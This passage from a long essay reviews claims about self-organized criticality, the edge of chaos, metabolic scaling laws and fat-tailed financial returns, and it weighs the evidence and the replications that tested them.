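which is an exact power law with tail exponent r/g. If the growth rate and the stopping rate are both 2% a year, the exponent is 1. Nothing in this process interacts with anything else, and there is no critical point for it to be near.

Avalanches can mislead in the same way. Watkins and colleagues point out that some sandpile models in which grains travel in only one direction produce power-law avalanches with no correlation between places. Bak and his co-authors were mainly interested in how strongly events at one place and time are correlated with events far away or much later, but they used avalanche sizes as a substitute because correlations are hard to measure. Many later authors forgot this and took any power law as a sign of criticality.

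Watkins and colleagues set three requirements for accepting a case of self-organized criticality. The system must show scaling that simple dimensional arguments can't explain, its correlations in space and time must follow power laws, and it must reach the critical point without outside tuning. They expect a system to meet all three if energy or material builds up slowly behind a threshold and is released in avalanches that end before much more arrives. They concede that these conditions may be incomplete, since a well-known model of forest fires appears to satisfy them but fails to scale.

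Rainfall comes close to self-organized criticality but does not fit it exactly. In 2006 Ole Peters and David Neelin plotted rainfall against the amount of water vapour in the air. Rainfall increased abruptly at a certain vapour density and varied most near that point, as expected near a phase transition. The atmosphere spent much of its time in this region. But it drifted above the transition as water evaporated and fell below it after showers, so it hovered around the critical value without settling there.

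The energies of solar flares follow a power law across eight powers of ten. In 1991 Edward Lu and Russell Hamilton built a sandpile-like model in which flares occur at random times. One study of the waiting times between flares agreed with the model, but another, which used softer X-rays, found a power law that contradicted it. Astronomers had observed the distribution of flare energies before the original sandpile model existed, so that distribution alone couldn't confirm self-organized criticality.

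Watkins and colleagues conclude that self-organized criticality exists, most clearly in computer models. They think it may be at work in earthquakes, solar flares and rainfall, but is "almost certainly not ubiquitous". Two of them, Jensen and Pruessner, had each written a book on the subject, which makes the group's concessions more persuasive than its praise. By their count the original papers had more than 6,600 citations, but some physicists who study materials now avoid the term. Plasma physicists have mostly dropped the strict theory and kept a looser idea, that energy escapes in bursts of many sizes.

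### Mass extinctions

In 1993 Bak and the physicist Kim Sneppen applied the idea to evolution. Their model places species in a ring and gives each a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step the least fit species and its two neighbours, which represent species that depend on it, get new random values. After many steps nearly all the species have a fitness above about 0.67, a threshold that is not set in advance. From then on, change comes in bursts, as one low value can set off a long series of replacements. The sizes of these bursts follow a power law. Bak and Sneppen compared the bursts to punctuated equilibrium, the palaeontologists' term for long periods of stability interrupted by rapid change.

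The physicists introduced the model to biologists without much tact. In 1995 Sneppen, Bak and colleagues wrote that there was "no theory deriving the consequences of Darwin's principles for macroevolution" and said they were responding to this challenge. In 1998 Bak published "Is biology too difficult for biologists?" in *Nature*. Shalizi and Bill Tozier, then both at the Santa Fe Institute, replied with a parody, "a simple model of the evolution of simple models of evolution".

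The fossil evidence came in 1997, when Ricard Solé, Bak and two colleagues, including the palaeontologist Michael Benton, whose database they used, reported in *Nature* that the record of extinctions had a 1/f spectrum. Fossils are dated to geological stages of unequal length, but the analysis needed values at equal intervals, so they interpolated between the dates. A year later James Kirchner and Anne Weil showed, also in *Nature*, that the interpolation had created the 1/f pattern, which disappeared without it. Interpolating along a straight line makes neighbouring values similar, and in the spectrum that similarity looks like memory in the data.

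Extinction sizes gave the theory a little more support. In 1996 the physicist Mark Newman found that they were compatible with a power law whose frequency exponent is about 2. He then showed that a much simpler model gives the same exponent. Each species in it can tolerate a certain amount of stress, and random shocks of varying strength hit all species at once, killing those that can't tolerate them. The species don't interact, so there are no avalanches. The shocks could be changes in climate or asteroid impacts, which geologists already had independent reasons to study. The Bak-Sneppen model also fits the data poorly, because its bursts follow an exponent of about 1.07. Newman and the physicist Richard Palmer later reviewed the family of extinction models, including several that don't need criticality. The fossil record has too few large extinctions to distinguish between models by the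 shape of a curve, and the 1/f result, which might have favoured criticality, was an artefact.

### Production chains

The most careful attempt to bring self-organized criticality into economics involved economists from the start. In 1993 Bak and Chen published a model of production with the economists José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford that addressed the puzzle of why business cycles are so large. If 10,000 firms of equal size receive independent shocks, the shocks mostly cancel, and total output varies in percentage terms by only about a hundredth as much as one firm's output. So economists usually looked for shocks that hit the whole economy at once.

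Each firm in the model belongs to a row, buys from two suppliers in the row behind it, and sells to two customers in the row in front. It makes goods in batches of two and keeps at most one unit in stock. If an order for one unit arrives and the firm has a unit in stock, it ships that unit and the chain of orders stops. If its stock is empty, it makes a batch, ships one unit, keeps the other, and orders one unit from each of its two suppliers, which then follow the same rules.

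A single order can therefore stop at once or spread through many rows. Over time a firm has to make as much as it sells, so it produces one batch for every two units ordered, and it places two new orders for each batch. Each order thus leads on average to exactly one more, which is the critical ratio, and no one has to tune it. The frequency of cascades falls as the 4/3 power of their size. This tail is so fat that independent shocks to individual buyers no longer cancel out in a large economy.

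The mathematics holds, but it depends on strong assumptions. Firms can't change suppliers or raise prices to discourage orders, and goods come only in lumps. The model was also purely theoretical, and the paper did not estimate it on the output of any real economy. Even so, it had much more success in publication than most work by physicists on economic questions. It came out in an economics journal, and in 1994 Scheinkman and Woodford presented the idea in the *American Economic Review*.

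Economists later proposed other explanations for why shocks to individual firms and industries do not cancel out across the economy. In 2011 Xavier Gabaix argued that they fail to cancel because some firms are enormous, and estimated that the 100 largest American firms account for about a third of the movements in output growth. In 2012 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed that shocks can also fail to cancel when a few industries supply many others. Both explanations rely on inequalities that economists can measure directly, and neither requires the economy to be at a critical point.

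### Neuronal avalanches

The liveliest remaining dispute is over the brain. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded slices of rat cortex on arrays of 60 electrodes. They divided the recordings into bins of a few milliseconds and defined an avalanche as a run of consecutive active bins with a silent bin at each end. Avalanche frequency followed a power law with exponent −1.5 for size and −2 for duration. Those are the exponents of a critical branching process, in which each active unit sets off one more on average. If the average is lower, activity dies out, and if it is higher, activity explodes.

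The neuroscientists Alain Destexhe and Jonathan Touboul became the leading critics. Experimenters count an electrode as active when its signal crosses a threshold they set, and in 2010 Destexhe and Touboul showed that applying a threshold to random noise can also produce apparent power laws. Supporters answered with a stricter test. In a critical system, the mean size of an avalanche should grow as a power of its duration, and the exponents of the size and duration distributions determine that power. If the size exponent is 1.5 and the duration exponent is 2, the power is (2 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 2. In 2012 Nir Friedman and colleagues reported that data from cortical cultures passed this kind of test. Touboul and Destexhe replied in 2017 that even units that don't interact can pass it if they share a fluctuating rate of activity. The test is still worth running because many systems fail it, but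 passing it doesn't establish criticality.

Electrodes also pick up only a tiny fraction of the neurons. Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann developed a correction for this in 2018 and estimated a branching ratio of about 0.98 in the cortex of living animals. At that ratio, one spike leads on average to about 50, counting itself, before activity dies out, whereas at exactly 1 the average would have no limit. The estimate fits the version of the theory in which the brain stays near a critical point with a margin of safety, but contradicts the version in which it sits exactly on one.

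Self-organized criticality also requires a system to reach the critical point unaided, and only a few experiments address this. In 2019 Zhengyu Ma, Keith Hengen and colleagues closed one eye in rats and recorded from the visual cortex for days. The signs of criticality broke down and then recovered within about two days, although the eye stayed closed. A self-tuning system should behave this way, and the result is better evidence than straight lines on log-log plots, but it relies on the avalanche measures that the critics dispute.

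In 2021 Destexhe and Touboul still found the evidence for criticality in the cortex insufficient. In 2025 Hengen and Woodrow Shew, both already prominent supporters of the idea, published an analysis of 140 data sets from 2003 to 2024 and concluded the opposite. They attributed the long controversy to a choice of analytical method unrelated to what the brain is doing, and proposed that criticality is a set point that healthy brains maintain. In their proposal, the set point is a product of biological regulation, which evolution could have shaped and illness could disturb. This is narrower and more testable than the 1987 proposal that criticality appears in almost any large system with a slow drive and a threshold.

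## The Santa Fe Institute, the edge of chaos and general laws of complexity

Some scientists saw self-organized criticality as the leading candidate for a single theory of all complex systems. Bak joined the faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, which had made the search for such a theory famous. In the early 1990s several people there hoped to find laws common to cells, brains, markets and ecosystems.

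### What the Institute promised

The founders began with the more modest aim of bringing subjects together, which did not require them to share any laws. Pines (1988), in *Original Foreword to the 1988 edition of Emerging Syntheses in Science*, records two workshops in October and November 1984, at which the physicist Murray Gell-Mann explained the idea of the institute. In *The Concept of the Institute*, the text of his talk, Gell-Mann argued that new subjects were forming where parts of old disciplines met. He stressed that subfields were joining, not whole disciplines, and his first example was the merger of particle physics with the study of the early universe. He told Wolfram that the institute would bring together physics and archaeology, linguistics and cosmology.

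The claim had grown by 1993. *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995) quotes a lecture from that year by John Holland, a computer scientist at the Institute and the University of Michigan. Holland said that economies, ecologies, immune systems, embryos, nervous systems and computer networks had enough in common to form one class, which the Institute called complex adaptive systems (CAS). He suspected that "general principles that govern all CAS behavior" existed and would point to solutions for problems such as AIDS and trade balances. The jacket of one popular book advertised a "unified way of thinking about nature, human social behavior, life and the universe itself".

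The hope for general laws had respectable precedents in universality and in thermodynamics, which applies to any engine, whatever its parts are made of. The advocates did not promise detailed forecasts. *Focusing on Complexity and Those Who Study It* (Stein, 1992) illustrates Holland's view with hurricanes. Nobody can say exactly when one will form, but forecasters expect a few each autumn and know roughly how they behave. A theory of economies might likewise describe recurring structures.

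Even inside the Institute, people disagreed about how far the search for general laws could go. The blurb of *Complexity* (1994), a volume of essays by scholars associated with the Institute, raises the question of whether there was enough synthesis to suggest that an overarching science was possible. The best way to find out was to state one of the proposed laws precisely enough to test it. The edge of chaos, the claim that systems compute or adapt best when poised between order and disorder, came closest to that precision.

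### Cellular automata and lambda

Researchers first tested the claim on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all change at once by the same fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. If each cell is 0 or 1 and has one neighbour on each side, the three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule lists the next state of the middle cell for each pattern. The majority rule, for example, gives 0 for 000, 001, 010 and 100, and 1 for the other four.

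Such simple rules can produce very varied behaviour, which Wolfram sorted into four classes. Some automata settle into a uniform state, some into a fixed or repeating pattern, and some into apparent randomness. The fourth class produces local structures that can last a long time, and Wolfram guessed that these automata could carry out any computation.

Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, looked for a dial that would move an automaton from one kind of behaviour to the next. Choose one state and call it quiescent. If there are K states and each cell looks at N cells, the rule lists K^N outputs. If n of them are the quiescent state, then

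λ = (K^N − n) / K^N.

When the only states are 0 and 1, with 0 quiescent, λ is the share of 1s in the list. The majority rule has λ = 1/2.

Langton set up a ring of 128 cells with four states and neighbourhoods of five, so its rule table had 4⁵ = 1,024 outputs. He started with every output quiescent and replaced a few at a time, so that λ rose gradually. At λ = 0.05 all activity died out after about two steps. At 0.20 the ring took seven to ten steps to settle, at 0.40 about 60, and at 0.45 almost 1,000. Near 0.50 the settling time became arbitrarily long. Above that, the ring reached random-looking patterns quickly, and more quickly as λ rose towards 0.75.

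This resembled a phase transition. Langton thought a system could compute only near the transition, because computing requires storing information, moving it around and letting one piece of it change another. A frozen system can store information but can't move it, and a chaotic one scrambles whatever it receives. He also suggested that life began near a phase transition and that evolution is the history of organisms learning to stay there.

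However, Langton had measured how automata behave, not how well they compute. His averages also hid a lot of variation, since two rules with the same mid-range λ could behave quite differently.

### Packard's experiment and the replication

The physicist Norman Packard, who coined the phrase "edge of chaos", had published an experiment in 1988 that seemed to supply the missing evidence. He tested automata on a problem involving a ring with an odd number of cells, each 0 or 1. If most cells start as 1, all should end as 1, and otherwise all should end as 0. This is trivial for anyone who can see the whole ring, but each cell's next state depended only on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side, so information had to travel a long way.

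A rule for seven cells is a list of 2⁷ = 128 outputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Packard searched them with a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on natural selection. It starts with random rules spread evenly over all values of λ and scores each by the share of cells that end up correct across many starting rings. It then replaces the worst rules with offspring of the rest, made by cutting two parents' lists at the same point, swapping the tails and flipping a few outputs at random.

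After 100 generations, the rules had gathered around λ = 0.23 and λ = 0.83. Packard had separately measured how fast a small disturbance spreads in automata of this type and put the transitions between order and chaos at roughly 0.25 and 0.80, so the rules seemed to have evolved to the edge of chaos on their own.

In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield repeated the experiment. They couldn't recover all of Packard's settings, so they chose reasonable ones and checked that small changes didn't alter the pattern of results. Each of their 30 runs used a population of 100 rules and a ring of 149 cells. In every generation, they tested each rule on 300 new starting rings, exactly half of them with a majority of 1s, and ran it for about 320 steps. The best 50 rules survived unchanged, and crossover and mutation produced the other 50.

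The rules clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57 instead. *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, a companion paper by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, reported that about two thirds of Packard's final rules lay in six narrow bands of λ around the transitions, compared with five of the 3,000 final rules in the replication.

Good rules should have λ near one half because the task treats 0s and 1s alike. A rule with λ below one half turns more patterns into 0 than into 1, so on some rings with a majority of 1s it will reduce their number. If the 1s become a minority, the rule will wrongly finish with all 0s. This happens more often the further λ is from one half. A rule that Peter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had devised for a different purpose has λ of exactly one half and scored 0.98 on the task. No evolved rule scored above 0.95.

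Chance also pushes rules toward the middle. In a random list of 128 outputs, the share of 1s typically differs from one half by only about 0.04, because balanced lists far outnumber lopsided ones. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced selection with random survival, most of the population drifted to the middle within about ten generations.

The two peaks on either side of one half came from a shortcut in the evolved rules. One kind of rule expanded any large block of 1s and otherwise let the ring fade to 0s. Such a rule fails if it creates a block of 1s by accident, which happens less often when λ is slightly below one half. The mirror-image rule expanded blocks of 0s and did best with λ slightly above one half. Whichever strategy appeared first in a run took over the population. The shortcut also explains why evolution stopped short of the best score, since the Gács rule treats 1s and 0s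 evenly.

Mitchell and colleagues were less certain about what had gone wrong in 1988. They added the penalty Packard had used for rules that resembled one another, but it changed little. They also learned from Packard that his algorithm had regularly injected new random rules and had a much higher mutation rate. They thought this might have kept his population from converging, making the clusters an artefact. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because extra randomness explains why rules stay scattered better than it explains the two peaks at the transitions, which the replication didn't reproduce.

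Langton warned that λ works poorly when there are few states and small neighbourhoods, and his own lists had at least 1,024 outputs, compared with 128 in Packard's. A defender of the edge of chaos could therefore object that λ was never meant for such small rules. If so, Packard's result doesn't count as evidence either, and in 1993 it was the only published experiment that linked λ to the ability to compute.

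As Mitchell and her colleagues acknowledged, the replication didn't refute the general idea. James Crutchfield, one of the three, and Karl Young, both physicists, had found that a simple equation that becomes chaotic as a parameter rises shows a sudden jump in computational structure at the onset of chaos. The replication's narrower result was that the majority task is a counterexample to the claim that any automaton doing a complex computation must have λ near a transition. If the claim is about the average automaton, somebody has to define the average and the measure of computation. Mitchell later complained to Horgan that proponents kept changing the definition in response to criticism, calling it "a moving target."

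The correction came from inside the community that had made the claim. The Santa Fe Institute helped pay for the replication, and Mitchell and colleagues thanked both Langton and Packard for discussions in the acknowledgements. They published the replication in *Complex Systems*, a specialist journal.

### Kauffman's gene networks

Stuart Kauffman, a biologist with a medical degree, made the boldest claim about living things, writing in *The Sciences of Complexity and Origins of Order* that complex adaptive systems "achieve, in a lawlike way, the edge of chaos". He thought the genetic systems of mice, humans, ferns, flies and birds all lay in the ordered regime, close to the boundary with chaos. He was more tentative in Edge's *Order for Free* (1995), where he suspected that species that evolve together bring one another to the edge of chaos, and added, "It's a very pretty idea. It may be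 right, too."

The claim rested on a model he had published in 1969. It has N genes, each either on or off. Each gene takes inputs from K others chosen at random, and a randomly chosen rule sets its response to each combination of inputs. With K = 2, there are four combinations and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. All the genes update together. Because the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually return to an earlier one, and it then repeats the same cycle for ever.

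The physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau worked out in 1986 where order ends. Take two copies of the network that differ in one gene. That gene feeds K others on average. Suppose each entry in a response rule is "on" with probability p. Changing an input swaps one random entry for another, and the two differ with probability 2p(1 − p). After one step the number of differing genes is therefore on average

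s = 2p(1 − p)K.

If s is below 1, the difference dies out, and if s is above 1, it spreads. When "on" and "off" are equally likely, s = K/2, so the boundary is at K = 2. If 80% of the entries are "on", the boundary moves to about K = 3.1. So networks with many connections can be orderly if their responses are lopsided enough.

Kauffman was excited by how few cycles he found at K = 2. A network of 100,000 genes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but his simulations suggested that the number of cycles was only about the square root of the number of genes. He interpreted each cycle as a type of cell. For 100,000 genes, the figure many biologists then assumed for humans, the square root is about 316, not far from the 250 or so human cell types then recognised. Kauffman called this "order for free" because it arises without natural selection.

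In 2003 Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein disproved the square-root law by showing that the number of cycles in these networks grows faster than any power of N. Earlier simulations had sampled too few starting states and missed most of the cycles. Humans also turned out to have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the square root of that number is only about 140.

The claim that real gene networks sit near the boundary has done better. In 2018 Bryan Daniels, Kauffman and colleagues examined 67 published models that specialists had built of particular cell processes. In nearly all of them, the average number of genes affected by a single change was close to 1, and the wiring alone didn't explain this. But that average describes only the first step after a disturbance. In "Models of cell processes are far from the edge of chaos" (2023), Kyu Hyong Park, Réka Albert and colleagues followed disturbances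 for longer in 72 such models and found that most faded away. Those that persisted often had little effect on what the cell finally did. Both groups relied on models, so their results partly reflect the modelers' choices.

### The idea returns in neural networks

The phrase "edge of chaos" has become popular again among researchers who study artificial neural networks, where it has a more exact meaning. In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues at Google analysed deep networks before training, when their connections are still random. They fed in two nearly identical inputs and tracked the difference from layer to layer, much as Derrida and Pomeau had followed a single altered gene. On one side of a boundary the difference shrinks until every input looks the same, while on the other it grows until similar inputs have nothing in common. The corrections passed backwards through the network during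 training shrink or grow in the same way. The closer the network starts to the boundary, the more layers it can have and still learn.

Aditya Cowsik, Surya Ganguli and colleagues extended this in 2024 to transformers, the design behind large language models. They derived two numbers from a network's starting settings, one for how quickly the internal representations of different words converge or separate, and one for how quickly the corrections grow or decay. Together the numbers predicted how well the network would perform after training, and it performed best when both were zero, which is the edge of chaos. This is the strongest result under that name, because the boundary comes from a calculation and the prediction could have failed. But it concerns how engineers should set up a network, and doesn't imply that evolution or markets find such a boundary unaided.

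Other recent papers use the phrase, or the idea behind it, more loosely. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Shiyang Zhang, David van Dijk and colleagues trained small language models to predict the output of cellular automata, using a different automaton for each model, then tested what the models could learn next. Those trained on fairly complex automata did better at reasoning puzzles and at predicting chess moves than those trained on very regular automata, and often better than those trained on highly chaotic ones. Here the training data, rather than the model, lie between order and chaos. Also in 2024, Kai Nakaishi and colleagues varied the temperature setting, which controls how random a language model's output is. They found what looks like a phase transition between repetitive text and gibberish, with natural language resembling the text at the boundary. Mitchell's old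 complaint applies to this literature as a whole, since results that support one meaning of the phrase are not evidence for another.

### Metabolic rate and body mass

The Institute also had a part in a general law with a specific exponent. A colleague there introduced Geoffrey West, a particle physicist at Los Alamos, to the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist, who were trying to explain why the energy an animal uses at rest grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its body mass. The physiologist Max Kleiber had reported this pattern in 1932. By this rule, an animal 10,000 times heavier than another needs about 1,000 times the energy. An older theory held that energy use should be proportional to skin area, because heat escapes through the skin. That gives a power of 2/3, and only about 460 times the energy.

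West, Brown and Enquist published their explanation in *Science* in 1997. They assumed that blood vessels branch until they reach every part of the body, that capillaries are the same size in all mammals, and that evolution has minimised the energy needed to pump the blood. Suppose that each vessel splits into n smaller ones. The derivation, in outline, has four steps:

1. Each vessel serves a region whose volume is proportional to the cube of the vessel's length. The smaller vessels must together serve the same region as their parent, so length shrinks by a factor of n^(−1/3) at each split.
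2. In the larger vessels, the least wasteful design keeps the total cross-section constant from one level to the next. The blood held in all the vessels of one level therefore changes only with their length, and is larger by n^(1/3) at each level up from the capillaries.
3. With N_c capillaries, going all the way up to the aorta multiplies the volume by N_c^(1/3). The capillaries together hold an amount proportional to N_c, so the aorta holds an amount proportional to N_c^(4/3). The largest vessels dominate the total.
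4. Blood volume is proportional to body mass M, so M grows as N_c^(4/3). Each capillary delivers the same amount of oxygen, so metabolic rate is proportional to N_c, and therefore to M^(3/4).

An animal must be 16 times as heavy to have eight times as many capillaries. The same reasoning gives other exponents, such as 3/8 for the radius of the aorta, where measurements had given about 0.36.

Ecologists and physiologists attacked both the data and the mathematics. In 2001 Peter Dodds, Dan Rothman and Joshua Weitz reanalysed the standard data sets and found little reason to prefer 3/4 to 2/3 for mammals and birds. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour compiled figures for 619 mammal species, corrected them for differences in body temperature, and got 2/3. Defenders of the theory replied that small species are so numerous that they dominate such a sample. When they first averaged the species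 within each band of body mass, so that every size counted equally, they got about 0.74. The choice between the exponents depended partly on how to weight species of different sizes.

In 2004 Jan Kozłowski and Marek Konarzewski argued that the model's assumptions contradicted one another, which its creators denied. In 2008 Van Savage, who had worked with West and Brown, showed with two colleagues that the model predicts an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for infinitely large animals. For mammals of realistic size, it predicts about 0.81, which fits the data worse. Two years later Tom Kolokotrones, Savage and others found that the mammal data don't follow a single power law, because they curve upwards on a logarithmic plot.

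The law also applies less widely than it once seemed to. In 2010 John DeLong, Brown and colleagues reported that metabolic rate grows faster than mass in bacteria, roughly in proportion to mass in single-celled organisms with nuclei, and as a power of mass near 3/4 only in animals. Other physicists had derived the same exponent from a more general argument about transport networks that doesn't assume repeated branching, so, as with avalanches, getting the right exponent doesn't establish the mechanism.

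Yet ecologists took the theory far more seriously than the edge of chaos. Brown set out a "metabolic theory of ecology" in the journal *Ecology* in 2004, and many papers in the field test, extend or dispute it. Two of the theory's three creators were ecologists, and it addressed a regularity that physiologists already considered important. It also predicted a specific number, so critics could take measurements instead of asking what the claim meant.

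### The charge of overpromising

In 1995 the Institute had six full-time researchers in Santa Fe, about 50 affiliates elsewhere and a budget of $5 million, about half of it from the federal government. The best-known attack on it came from John Horgan, a staff writer at Scientific American, who thought that its publicity had far outrun its results. Several of the critics he quoted were insiders. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found the Institute, complained of "tremendous hype" and of colleagues who noticed that a simulation looked like some natural process and immediately treated it as a model of that process. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who had twice visited for a week, called artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike behaviour in computers, "basically a fact-free science".

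Horgan himself thought that complexity research depended on a faulty inference, from the fact that simple rules on a computer can produce complicated patterns to the conclusion that simple rules must lie behind the complicated patterns in the world. He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it can still be a reasonable hypothesis to check case by case, as Mitchell and colleagues did with Packard's automata. Horgan also cited a 1994 paper in *Science* by Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who argued that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system to be true. But that applies equally to models of groundwater or climate, so it gives no special reason to distrust those made in Santa Fe.

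His complaint about definitions was stronger. The physicist Seth Lloyd had collected at least 31 definitions of complexity, and *Econophysics and Economic Complexity* (Rosser, 2008) gives a later count of 45, though many were variations on one another. One of the more precise definitions measures a text's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would print it, which makes random typing more complex than *Finnegans Wake*.

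In *The Chaoplexity Delusion* (2024), Horgan also groups complexity with earlier movements that had hoped to unify science, including chaos, cybernetics and catastrophe theory. Wiener founded cybernetics in the 1940s, extending his account of feedback to both animals and machines. The French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory, which classifies the ways a smoothly changing system can change abruptly. In the 1970s its enthusiasts applied it to prison riots and stock-market crashes, until the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked those applications in *Nature* in 1977. Chaos theory showed that simple equations can produce behaviour that is unpredictable in practice.

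The comparison is fair about the hope of unification, which failed each time, but it is less damaging to the research. Engineers still use feedback theory, and weather services run many slightly different forecasts because of what they learned from chaos theory. Horgan accepts that these movements left useful tools. The economist Rosser groups almost the same list as the "four C's" (cybernetics, catastrophe, chaos and complexity) and treats them as one family of models that economists can use.

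The replies to Horgan differed a good deal. The economist Brian Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration. But journalists can't account for all of it, because Holland, Langton and Kauffman made their claims in their own lectures and papers. Bak went further than they did, expecting economics, psychology and evolutionary biology to become hard sciences within years. Philip Anderson, who sat on the Institute's board, largely sided with the critics. He thought that a few principles, such as those of statistical mechanics, apply very widely, but he warned against assuming that a principle that works at one level of nature works at all of them.

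Mitchell gave up the search for a unified theory but stayed in the field. She told Horgan that she didn't know what such a theory would mean. One could call all complex systems aspects of the same principles, she said, but she doubted that this would be useful. In her 2009 book *Complexity: A Guided Tour* she answered him at greater length. She conceded that there was no general theory yet and compared the field to the study of heat before Sadi Carnot, when physicists were making progress without settled concepts. Stein had offered the same defence in 1992 and credited it to Doyne Farmer. The analogy has a weakness, though. Physicists before Carnot disagreed about what heat was but could agree on a thermometer reading, whereas complexity researchers have dozens of proposed measures and no agreement on which to use.

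Some scientists remained suspicious of the word "complexity". In about 2002 the University of Chicago Magazine reported that the Institute's insistence on laws of complexity irritated many academics, and it quoted a scientist named Jaeger who avoided the term because buzzwords are hard to pin down. Stein mentions a particle physicist with a sign on the office door reading "Institute for Simple Systems".

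The Institute has always judged itself a success, but it describes the success differently now. In the Winter 1994 bulletin of the Santa Fe Institute, its president pointed to growing funds, more requests for visits, and the spread of its approach to other research centres, which are signs of influence rather than general laws. *SFI Press publishes Emerging Syntheses in Science*, a notice the Institute issued 35 years after its founding meetings, lists the physics of living systems, the mathematics of society and the nature of the mind as especially fruitful areas. *The Complex World*, a 2024 introduction to the field by the current president, David Krakauer, traces it to older work on entropy, evolution, dynamics and computation. This account is closer to Gell-Mann's talk of subfields joining than to Holland's principles for all complex adaptive systems.

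## Fat-tailed financial returns

In 1998 four physicists at Boston University reported the best-known result in econophysics, that large changes in share prices follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 3. Like the 3/4 power in biology, the claim was precise enough for others to check. But economists had been arguing over the exponent since 1963, and some had already published estimates in the same range.

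A return is the change in the logarithm of a price over some period, which for small changes is almost the same as the percentage change. In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled prices on the Paris exchange as a random walk with normally distributed steps. This was a natural guess because, according to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent shocks approaches a normal curve if the shocks have finite variance.

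### Cotton and infinite variance

Benoit Mandelbrot, a mathematician at IBM, challenged this picture in 1963 with a study of cotton prices. Large moves were much too common for a normal curve. Daily and monthly price changes also had distributions of the same shape, differing only in width. To explain both facts, Mandelbrot proposed a family of stable distributions that the mathematician Paul Lévy had studied in the 1920s. Meerschaert and Scheffler give his tail exponent for cotton as about 1.7.

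Eugene Fama, a young economist at the University of Chicago, tested the idea on the 30 shares in the Dow Jones average and published his results in 1965. Under a normal curve, a share should move by more than five standard deviations about once in 7,000 years. Fama found that such moves happened about once every three or four years. He concluded that a stable distribution with an exponent below 2 described daily returns better than a normal curve did.

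The risk of large losses depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 3, moves twice as large are 8 times rarer, but with 1.7 they are only about 3.2 times rarer. Moves ten times as large are 1,000 times rarer with an exponent of 3 and about 50 times rarer with 1.7.

An exponent below 2 also implies an infinite variance. Under a power law, the frequency of moves of size x falls as x^(−α−1). Variance is an average of squares, so moves of that size contribute in proportion to

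x² · x^(−α−1) = x^(1−α).

The sum of these contributions over all sizes is finite only if α is greater than 2. With α = 1.7, the sample variance does not converge as the sample grows, because occasional record-breaking days keep pushing it up. Economists used variance to measure risk, and the standard methods of choosing a portfolio or fitting a regression assumed that it was finite.

### Stability under addition

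A distribution is stable if the sum of several independent draws has the same shape as a single draw, apart from its centre and width. A month's return is the sum of about 20 daily returns, so this property would explain why Mandelbrot's daily and monthly changes looked alike. The sum of n draws is n^(1/α) times as wide as one draw. The normal curve is the special case α = 2, so over 20 days it becomes √20, or about 4.5, times as wide. With α = 1.7, the distribution becomes about 5.8 times as wide.

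Power laws with an exponent above 2 behave differently. When returns have fat tails, a very large sum usually owes its size to one very large term. The chance that a sum of n returns exceeds a high threshold x is therefore about n times the chance for a single return:

Pr(sum > x) ≈ n C x^(−α).

To compare shapes, set the threshold at k times the width of the sum. If α is below 2, then x = k n^(1/α), the n cancels, and the chance is C k^(−α) for daily and monthly returns alike. If α is above 2, the variance is finite and the width grows as √n. Then x = k√n, and the chance is

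C k^(−α) n^(1−α/2),

which shrinks as n grows. With an exponent of 3, monthly returns should exceed a given number of widths about 4.5 times less often than daily returns do. The two hypotheses therefore make different predictions about monthly data, which economists had in plenty. The calculation assumes that returns on different days are independent, an assumption that later proved important.

### What economists found, 1972 to 1997

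Many economists took up the idea. Daniel and Sornette name Merton Miller and Richard Roll at Chicago, Paul Samuelson at MIT and Thomas Sargent at Carnegie Mellon among its early followers. Paul Cootner and Clive Granger opposed it, arguing that statisticians had no working theory for stable laws other than the normal distribution. Cootner wrote in 1964 that if Mandelbrot was right, almost all of economists' statistical tools were obsolete. Losing those tools would have been a real problem, but it had no bearing on whether cotton prices followed a stable law.

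The evidence turned against the stable-law hypothesis in the 1970s. In 1972 Robert Officer found that daily and monthly share returns had fatter tails than a normal curve but thinner ones than a stable law. The tails became thinner as he summed daily returns over longer periods, and the standard deviation behaved like a well-defined quantity. Both findings contradict a stable law with an exponent below 2.

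In 1974 Robert Blattberg and Nicholas Gonedes compared stable laws with Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. Its tail exponent equals a parameter called the degrees of freedom, so its variance is finite when this exceeds 2. Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż (2021) note in *Financial Return Distributions* that a stable law with an exponent of about 1.6 fitted the middle of the 1974 data. But Student's t described the returns better overall. Fama also changed his mind, and his 1976 textbook treated monthly returns as approximately normal.

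Student's t arises when each return is normal but its variance changes at random from day to day. A mixture of calm and volatile days has fat tails even if no single day's distribution does. In 1973 Peter Clark applied a similar idea to cotton futures, close to Mandelbrot's example. In his model, prices follow an ordinary random walk, but trading is faster on some days than on others.

Mandelbrot had noticed in 1963 that large changes tend to follow large changes. The economist Robert Engle turned this pattern, called volatility clustering, into a model in 1982. He first applied it to British inflation, and others soon applied it to financial returns. In its simplest form,

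r_t = σ_t ε_t, and σ_t² = a + b r²_(t−1),

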